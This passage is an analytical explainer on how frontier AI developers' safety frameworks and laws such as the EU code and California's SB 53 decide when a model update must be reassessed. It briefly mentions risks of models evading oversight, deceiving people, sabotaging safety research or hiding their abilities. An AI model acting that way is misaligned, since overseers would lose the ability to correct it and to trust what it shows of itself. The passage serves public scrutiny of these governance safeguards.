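There is a better explanation in Anthropic's other statements. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 2's first stage was useful for deciding when to reassess models that were clearly below the thresholds. It is less useful for a model that may already be at one, because the risk then needs continuous attention whether or not the next version gains 4x. In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic also said it wanted Risk Reports to be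 more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months.

These reports are thorough, but they can lag behind releases. Since version 3.4, a Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date can miss the report, and the next one may not appear for another six months. If Anthropic does not consider the model significantly more capable, about seven months could pass between its release and the first Risk Report that covers it. A model that Anthropic publicly released and withdrew between two coverage dates would not have to appear in any Risk Report.

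On the other hand, version 3 closes a gap in version 2. Under version 2, an update below the 4x line could go without any published assessment if the next comprehensive assessment was of a different model. Version 3 requires every public model still in service on the coverage date to appear in a Risk Report, however small the change that produced it.

A second objection is that the new trigger depends on Anthropic's own judgement. "Significantly more capable" has no number attached, and the duty arises only when Anthropic determines that a model meets the description. Even people who have seen the confidential evidence can dispute such judgements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drew on a private version of the August 2026 report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed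 with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Thresholds can also change between reports. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Version 3.1 replaced this with either models that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed significantly to the research, so offsetting a slowdown from other causes is not enough. A reviewer who finds different conclusions in two Risk Reports should check whether they reflect a change in the model or in the threshold.

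### What outsiders can check under version 3

Outsiders can use dates alone to check whether Risk Reports are on schedule. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and linked to a first Risk Report from that month. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the August report on 14 August, so the report was public at least ten days before the six-month limit, counting from the day the policy took effect. METR refers to the "July 15th models", which suggests a coverage date of 15 July. If so, the report came out within the permitted 30 days.

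A reviewer can also check the report's contents by listing the public models in service on the coverage date and seeing whether the report deals with each one, alone or in a group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section where the reviewer can quickly find out whether the policy has changed since the previous report. For a model released between reports, the reviewer can look in the system card for an analysis of how the model changes the overall risk.

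If there is no such analysis, it is difficult to show that Anthropic broke the rule. An outsider with a well-supported estimate of 10x could argue under version 2 that the trigger had been met, but under version 3 the same estimate shows at most that Anthropic's judgement was questionable. Anthropic's launch material may be better evidence, because advertising a model as a major advance on everything the company has released is hard to reconcile with publishing no risk analysis.

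The 30-day rule for internal models is even harder to check, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, which outsiders do not see. The August report described an unreleased system called Model 2, more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and already in heavy internal use, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement, though a smaller one than Mythos Preview. The policy allows Anthropic to add models voluntarily, so Model 2's inclusion in the report doesn't prove that the company had judged its risks to be significantly greater. To know whether the deadline applied, a reviewer would need the internal record of what Anthropic concluded about Model 2, and when.

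## Finding the rule in force: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic kept a numerical trigger until February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each started with one but dropped it about a year earlier. For most of their recent releases, a reviewer has to interpret words such as "significant" and "material" instead.

### OpenAI's beta framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and it remained the company's rule for sixteen months. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous action by models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". That included testing whenever effective compute increased by more than 2x or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough".

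The 2x figure was only one example of when tests were required. An update that gained 1.5x still needed tests if the gain was non-trivial. Some outside readers treated the figure as the main requirement. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the rule as evaluations at least every 2x increase in effective training compute.

On paper, OpenAI's 2x threshold was stricter than Anthropic's 4x, since four routine improvements of 1.2x each are enough to pass it. But OpenAI's framework did not define effective compute or name the baseline for comparison, so gains spread over several updates might never have counted as 2x. The promise to catch any non-trivial change helps, because small gains eventually add up to one.

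Improvements that involved no training could also matter. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting models. They now estimate that a model still in training will reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months, when its training finishes. They report this urgently, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has sufficient protections.

OpenAI planned to test versions of each model fine-tuned for the misuse in question, without safety measures. The team in charge would keep a scorecard of the risks and report monthly to the company's leadership and board. Independent auditors would check the evaluations. OpenAI promised to show the reports and decisions to its board and, with some redactions, its staff, but made no such promise to the public. An outsider could estimate whether a model had gained 2x, but had no assurance of seeing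 whether OpenAI then ran the tests.

The beta framework was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. Version 2 replaced it the next day.

### Version 2 and unexpected gains

In version 2, OpenAI shifted the focus from how much a model had gained to how close it might be to a capability threshold. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. (A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a deployment and how well they work.) OpenAI gave four examples of what this covers:

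- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- AI agents that substantially extend the limits of what AI can do, including important ones that only OpenAI uses
- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer fit, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

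Whether the framework covers a point release can therefore depend on how OpenAI labels it. The framework covers a frontier model however small its capability gain, but it covers an incremental update only if the gain is unexpectedly significant. OpenAI named o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but did not define the term.

In a footnote, OpenAI presumes that distilled, fine-tuned and quantized versions of a model below the High threshold need no additional safety measures. The presumption is about safety measures, not tests, but a developer that expects to need no new measures has little reason to test. It does not apply to versions of a model that has crossed the High threshold.

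OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is circular. An unexpected gain brings an update under the framework, but OpenAI can discover that gain only by measuring it. If staff expect a small improvement and skip the tests, nobody learns whether they were right. OpenAI misjudged the sycophantic GPT-4o update in this way less than two weeks after version 2 of the framework took effect.

Taken literally, "unexpectedly" would also exempt an update that OpenAI had designed to be much stronger. The general rule should cover such an update if the planned gain could plausibly bring it to a threshold.

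OpenAI addresses the circularity with Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that take few resources to run. It had found that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training, and it wanted tests that could keep up with those releases. For each test, staff decide in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the preset levels, the group can recommend no further action. It can also conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests.

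This does not solve the problem, because OpenAI has not promised to run the tests on every update. Version 2 requires them only for models that the framework covers, so someone must first decide whether an update is covered. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but only if someone recognises that a case is unclear and brings it to the group. OpenAI may well screen every update in practice, since an automated test is easy to repeat.

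OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it, although the company's board can reverse those decisions. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. Outsiders have no right to the summary, so they may never learn that the group considered an update and decided the framework did not cover it.

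The general rule may also cover fewer updates as models improve. Version 2 has six thresholds: High and Critical in each of three areas. Suppose a model has reached High in biology and OpenAI has written a Safeguards Report for that risk. The rule would then cover an improved version on biology grounds only if that version might reach Critical. This is partly reasonable, because the protections for a High model are already in place. But the gap between the two levels is wide, and a stronger model gives more help to an attacker who gets past those protections.

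### What OpenAI left out of the change log

The 2x trigger does not appear in version 2. OpenAI's appendix of twelve "key changes" does not list the trigger's removal or the end of the monthly reports. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned readers not to rely on the appendix because it was incomplete. A reviewer needs to compare the two full texts to find out what changed.

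There were good reasons to drop the 2x figure. Doubling effective compute can leave a weak model far from every threshold, and a much smaller gain can take a strong model across one. The figure was also hard to enforce because it had no stated baseline or method of measurement.

Still, outsiders could use it. Someone with good evidence of a 5x gain could show that the beta framework called for tests. Under version 2, the same person would have to show that the gain had surprised OpenAI or had brought the model within plausible reach of a threshold. OpenAI holds most of the evidence on both points internally.

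OpenAI also did not define the "major deployments" for which it promised to publish results. It said it would describe the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each of the three areas and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. A reviewer can check whether a system card covers these. If OpenAI publishes no card, it can say that the deployment was not major or that the framework never covered it.

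### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Its Preparedness Framework remained in force, and OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model update released since then can fall under both frameworks.

The two frameworks define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's newer framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the newer framework's upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, so a reviewer can compare findings on those weapons across the two.

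Under the newer framework, OpenAI writes a Model Report on each covered model. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it will update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". It must complete a risk assessment before updating the report. One example OpenAI gives is a model whose capabilities materially change through further post-training, which could describe many point releases. This trigger for reassessment is clearer than the one in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI still judges whether a change is material.

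OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if any of these exemptions applies:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer, under a test in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

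OpenAI has committed to making a decision at each six-month point, but it has not promised to announce the result. It could therefore follow the rule several times for the same model without any public sign.

The exemption for a forthcoming model saves staff from revising one report just before they finish another. But it depends on a planned launch, which can be delayed, and the older model may stay in service long after its successor arrives. The exemption for unchanged capabilities has a different weakness, because OpenAI needs some measurement of the model to know that its capabilities have not changed.

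That measurement could come from the framework's "light touch evaluations", which OpenAI would use to decide whether a model needs more protections or a revised report. But OpenAI has said only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, and that the occasions "may include" the release of an updated model. It can release an update without running one and still comply with this part of the framework, so missing results are not evidence of a breach.

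When OpenAI makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish a changelog with its reasons. A reviewer checking a very recent release should look again a month later, in case the rule had changed by the release date but the change had not yet been published.

### Whether version 2 is still current

OpenAI committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and updating it if needed. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

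Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company was still applying the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In version 2, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. No version 3 appears to have been published by early December 2026, so version 2 is the text to use for OpenAI's releases up to then.

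Astra's result complicates how the general rule applies to its updates, because Version 2 has no cybersecurity threshold above Critical. If a Safeguards Report already addresses the Critical risk, the rule, read literally, could cover an updated Astra only because of biology or AI self-improvement. OpenAI's examples would still cover an update that counted as a frontier model or had an unexpectedly significant gain.

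### Google DeepMind's first two versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 May 2024 and uses Critical Capability Levels, which are similar to OpenAI's capability thresholds. In version 1.0, the company said it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind explained what it meant by effective compute, a single measure that combines model size, the amount of data, computing power and better algorithms. It estimated that a 6x increase would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits a common rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data. If both grow equally, a 6x increase in compute multiplies each by √6, or about 2.4.

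The company planned to match its tests to these intervals by designing "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Passing meant the model had shown worrying abilities. A model that failed should still be below the critical level at the next round of tests. Anthropic's first policy had combined a 6x buffer with tests at every 4x, which left some room for delay. Google DeepMind's minimum buffer was only as wide as the interval between tests, so if a test was late, a model could reach a critical level before being tested again.

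A reviewer should be careful about treating these figures as obligations, because Google DeepMind described them as aims and planned to have the framework in operation by early 2025. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, dropped the figures at about the time they were due to take full effect. A 2024 Gemini update that gained 6x without new tests would have missed an aim rather than broken a commitment.

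In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind stated that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", as well as any of them that could show "an exceptional increase in capabilities" over previous models. It might test more often if progress was too fast for the safety buffer. The framework set no interval and did not define "exceptional", so an outsider had almost nothing to check an individual update against. This version was in force in spring 2025, when requests for a single Gemini 2.5 Pro preview went to three different models within three months.

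### Version 3.0's rule for later versions of a model

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, set a specific rule for updates. The company would carry out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version of that model would need another assessment if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company reasoned that such a change might alter the risks or undermine its grounds for accepting them.

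To spot these changes, staff ran automated benchmarks and other capability tests, for example at the end of a training run. The tests covered areas such as coding, reasoning and multilingual ability. An outsider could follow part of this process by comparing the benchmark results Google published for the two versions.

However, Google DeepMind had to reassess later versions of a model only until it retired that model or deployed a more capable one. A developer that sells several models at once could therefore substantially improve an older or cheaper one without having to reassess it. Google DeepMind could also skip steps of an assessment if the earlier work was still appropriate.

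### The two-part test in version 3.1

Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is easy to miss. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, it was the only version to come out without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a note to its announcement of version 3.0. The procedure in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has four steps:

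1. **Decide whether the release is a new model.** Two versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, whatever names they have. A new frontier model needs a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external deployment, although Google DeepMind may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.
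2. **Measure the change.** For a new version of an existing model, staff carry out a "material capability change assessment" after a post-training run. They look at the model's origin, size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. They compare it with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, and ask whether it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
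3. **Judge what the change means for risk.** If it does, Google DeepMind considers whether the gain could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. This could happen if the new version had reached a critical level that the old one had not. Staff may run a lighter set of early warning evaluations to help them decide.
4. **Carry out the full assessment if both answers are yes.** Staff then run early warning evaluations for specific threats, with suitable tools and enough computation to show what the model can do. If either answer is no, the framework does not require a full assessment.

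Suppose a fully assessed Gemini model scores 60% on a general coding benchmark, and a new version scores 75% after more post-training. Staff might call this a material increase. If light tests then show the model is still well below every dangerous level, Google DeepMind can release it without a full assessment. If the next version scores 80%, staff have to consider the whole 20-point gain, because they compare it with the fully assessed model.

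The step on risk makes the trigger narrower than in version 3.0, where a material increase in performance was enough by itself. In its list of changes, Google DeepMind mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". As with OpenAI's version 2, a reviewer has to compare the full texts to find the change.

Other changes make the rule broader. Version 3.1 no longer has the clause that ended the duty once a more capable model was available. Google DeepMind also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark risks that are significant but not severe. One applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another to a model's ability to evade basic oversight. An update can now cross more levels, and crossing one could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks.

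Google DeepMind's procedure deals with the circularity better than OpenAI's version 2, because staff measure each new version before they decide whether it needs a full assessment. But they rely mainly on general benchmarks. An update could make a model much better at solving problems in a virology laboratory while barely changing its average scores. The lighter early warning evaluations might reveal this, but they are optional.

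Google DeepMind also has no set point for assessing an update that only lets the model think longer or use new tools, because it schedules the change assessment for the end of a post-training run. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is clearer about such updates, since it covers significant new features that make an earlier report out of date.

Outsiders can estimate the performance gain from public benchmarks, but they cannot see how Google DeepMind judged the gain's effect on risk. They also may not know whether two releases share a foundational training run unless Google discloses it. The framework does not commit Google DeepMind to publishing its change assessments. Google DeepMind's safety page refers readers to its safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for summaries. Version 3.1 was the newest version listed on that page in July 2026, and a reviewer of a later release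 should check the list again.

### One update under each rule

The earlier example of Heron 4.1 illustrates the differences. It gained 5x in the five months after Heron 4's full assessment. Suppose that its developer expected the gain, that Heron 4.1 is still far below every dangerous level, and that it counts as an update to an existing model.

OpenAI's beta framework would have required tests because the 5x gain exceeded its 2x trigger. Under version 2, the developer could argue that the gain was expected and that the model had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a gain of this size could be a material change, but the developer would have to reassess the model only if the gain had undermined the case for accepting its risks.

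Google DeepMind's version 1.0 would have called for tests after three months of fine-tuning progress, even though 5x is below the 6x threshold. Version 2.0 is unclear on whether tests would be required. Version 3.0 would probably have required an assessment because the performance gain was material, if no more capable model was already available. Version 3.1 would require staff to measure the gain, but they could stop once they judged that it did not affect the case for accepting the model's risks.

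| Framework and version | Published | Trigger for reassessing an update | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, beta | 18 December 2023 | Any non-trivial capability change, including a gain of more than 2x in effective compute | Benchmark gains that suggest more than 2x, but not the monthly reports |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold not yet addressed, or an unexpectedly significant gain | Whether a system card exists and covers all three areas, but not decisions about which updates the framework covers |
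| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | For models under the EU's AI Act, reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds; separately, a decision every six months on updating the reports for the most capable models | System cards and the framework's changelog, but not necessarily the six-monthly decisions |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | An aim to test at every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Release dates and estimated gains |
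| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | "Regular" tests of the most powerful models, and tests after a possible exceptional increase | Any published test results, with no set interval to compare them against |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until the model retires or a more capable one is out | Benchmark gains, and whether a more capable model was already available |
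| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | A material capability gain that could also undermine the case for accepting the risks | Benchmark gains and any assessment in a model card, but not the judgement about risk |

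## Finding the rule in force: other developers, public pledges and law

Other developers' frameworks vary more than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found rules on the timing or frequency of tests in nine. It listed none for xAI, Cohere or Nvidia. When a framework is vague, critics often turn to the pledges companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024. For recent releases, they can also turn to the law.

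### Other developers' triggers

Naver, a South Korean internet company, has the simplest rule. According to METR, Naver aims to test its AI systems every quarter for the risk that people lose control of them, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. The quarterly and sixfold figures resemble those in Google DeepMind's first framework, which were also aims.

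Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a light screen and a deeper assessment. The screen is a set of hard benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering. Microsoft runs it on its most advanced models several times during development, including after post-training and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. If Microsoft publishes the dates, outsiders can check whether it kept to that interval.

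Microsoft also screens any model that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. Few point releases would meet this condition, because post-training usually takes far less compute. The European Commission uses the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's legal duties.

Microsoft gives the deeper assessment to models that show frontier capabilities in the initial screening. It repeats that assessment only after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", such as significant fine-tuning that might affect dangerous capabilities. In the February 2026 change log, Microsoft says it adjusted how often it repeats the assessment, but gives neither the old interval nor the new one. A reviewer of a 2025 release therefore needs the original text from February 2025.

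Meta's rule concerns publication. The company released version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, together with Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post that introduced its first safety report under the new rules, on the model Muse Spark. Meta promises a "preparedness report" on an updated model, "as appropriate", in these cases:

- The update is significant and involves a substantial increase in computing resources, compared with the cumulative total for the last version that had a published report.
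- The update is significant and the model has crossed a risk threshold.
- Significant changes, such as new tools or the ability to handle images, materially increase the model's capabilities in the areas of risk that Meta tracks.

Outsiders can identify Meta's baseline because it is the last version with a published report. Meta also covers updates that involve no training, which Google DeepMind's procedure handles poorly. But Meta gives no figure for a "substantial" increase in compute. It also presumes that a "non-material" modification keeps the original model's risk rating, even if the modification makes the model more capable in a dangerous area. Meta itself decides which modifications are non-material, and it does not define the term.

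Meta does set one relevant numerical threshold, for cybersecurity. It gives a model simple hacking exercises and calculates its chance of solving them at least once in ten tries. If this reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk and delays deployment until it has run harder tests. A model with a 13% chance on each independent try would reach the threshold, since 1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75. Because the threshold applies to the model's level of ability rather than its gain over an earlier version, a small update to a model just below it could require the harder tests.

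Amazon promises to re-evaluate its deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" means that a possible gain is enough to trigger the duty. This avoids the circularity of OpenAI's rule for incremental updates, but Amazon would still not re-evaluate an update that its staff wrongly considered minor. In its entry for the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme for voluntary disclosure, Amazon wrote "materially" instead of "meaningfully", and it defines neither word.

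In a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) committed to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. In between, it "may" run smaller tests at trigger points, and these "may include" the release of an updated model. The framework therefore doesn't require xAI to run the smaller tests or to treat an updated model as a trigger. A separate passage requires evaluations before "our models" are released for public use. This might cover an updated Grok, but xAI does not specify whether each new version counts. For releases in the first half of 2026, the relevant text is xAI (2025), dated 31 December 2025.

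Under the policy METR quotes, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below a dangerous level if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below that level. An updated model could therefore improve greatly without deeper tests, as long as it still scored below the outside model. This saves effort for a company that trails the leaders, but it works only if the benchmarks measure the dangerous abilities.

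| Developer | Number | Interval | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | A sixfold increase in performance | Every quarter, as a goal | None quoted |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning with more than a third of the base model's compute | A screen at least every six months | "Material changes" before a repeat of the deeper assessment |
| Meta | 75% on simple hacking exercises, which leads to harder tests | None | A "substantial" increase in compute, or a material gain in dangerous capabilities |
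| Amazon | None | None | A "major" update that could "meaningfully enhance" capabilities |
| xAI | None | A full assessment at least once a year | Optional smaller tests, perhaps when an updated model comes out |

### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report on every significant new public release within the commitments' scope, including the safety evaluations the company had carried out. Critics cite this promise when a developer releases a model without a system card.

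The commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Almost every major release since July 2023 is within scope if the comparison is always with the models of that month. If the frontier moves, a point release that improves on its predecessor but trails a competitor's best model is outside it. A critic also has to show that the release was "significant" and "new", and a developer can dispute both for an incremental update.

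The pledge is also a weaker basis for criticizing recent releases. The companies intended it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and laws in Europe and California now cover many of those issues. The pledge was also a promise to publish, and did not commit anyone to repeat dangerous-capability tests when a model changed.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closer to a promise about testing. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A cheaper or smaller model may fall outside that definition even after a large improvement.

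The Seoul text has no reassessment trigger. Each company agreed to publish a framework with its own thresholds, so whether an update broke the pledge usually depends on the company's framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, listed six signatories that had not produced one as of December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

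The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. This general promise does not require a system card for each release.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations to have. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to its models.

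The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle. A point release built on an old pretrained model would therefore normally count as an update to that model, and the code's rules on updates matter more here than its rules on new models.

METR quotes three relevant rules from the code. Developers that sign must run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at appropriate trigger points. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures, so the release of an update need not be a trigger point. Signatories commit to running the tests at the points they choose, but xAI's framework and OpenAI's governance framework both use "may" for the corresponding tests. A reviewer who reads only those frameworks could therefore underestimate what the code requires.

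Developers must also update the Model Report, which sets out a model's risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". OpenAI's governance framework uses the same condition. The update requires a full risk assessment as well as a revised report. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish both before making the change available.

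A developer must send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Each of these updates also requires a full assessment, so the one full assessment a year that xAI commits to looks too infrequent for its most capable model, unless one of the code's exemptions applies.

OpenAI's governance framework lists the same exemptions. The exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model normally requires the reference model to have completed a full assessment or to have been on the market before the code appeared. Broadly, the developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference that would increase the risk. The newer model should score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor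 gains that do not materially increase the risk.

This exemption suits an update that changes a model's tone or lowers its cost. It is harder to apply to a point release that the developer advertises as much better at coding, because coding ability can contribute to cyberattacks. The developer could still argue that the gain leaves the risk unchanged. Terms such as "minor", "material" and "reasonable grounds" have no numerical definition.

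The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It receives the Model Reports, but the public does not automatically see them. A developer may therefore have sent the AI Office a new document even if none appears on its website.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions taking effect a year later, according to the National Law Review. It does not apply to earlier releases such as GPT-4.1. The law covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

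The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning. The original model is below the limit, but the update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

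The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a report. The law does not limit how high a developer can set that threshold, so a developer could set it high and publish no report for most point releases. But an outsider can hold the developer to its published definition, and can object if the framework contains none.

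SB 53 made developers' compliance with their published frameworks enforceable, but let them decide what triggers a reassessment. It would apply to Heron 4.1, the hypothetical update with a 5x gain and no safety document, if the developer were large enough and the model passed the compute limit. The developer would then have broken the law if its framework required a reassessment and nobody ran the tests. If staff ran the tests but published no report, the developer would have broken the law only if Heron 4.1 was a substantially modified version under the developer's own criteria.

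A reviewer also has to identify which document the law makes binding. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaching that policy alone may not violate California law. OpenAI's counterpart is the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company describes some practices under its Preparedness Framework as going beyond legal requirements.

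The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted reports for five years, so the evidence should still exist if an investigation begins long after a release.

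California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but only the Legislature can adopt them.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet governed any release. The state Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

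The amended RAISE Act follows California's SB 53, so it probably also depends on developers' own definitions of a substantial modification. Microsoft already screens any model covered by the frontier requirements of the EU's AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned a point release, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which launched in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

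The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a High-level model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch. The group did not allege that OpenAI had skipped a reassessment. OpenAI had tested the model, published a system card and announced that the model had crossed a threshold.

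OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company had explained in the system card that these protections were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

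The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be certain that the new one lacked that ability. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

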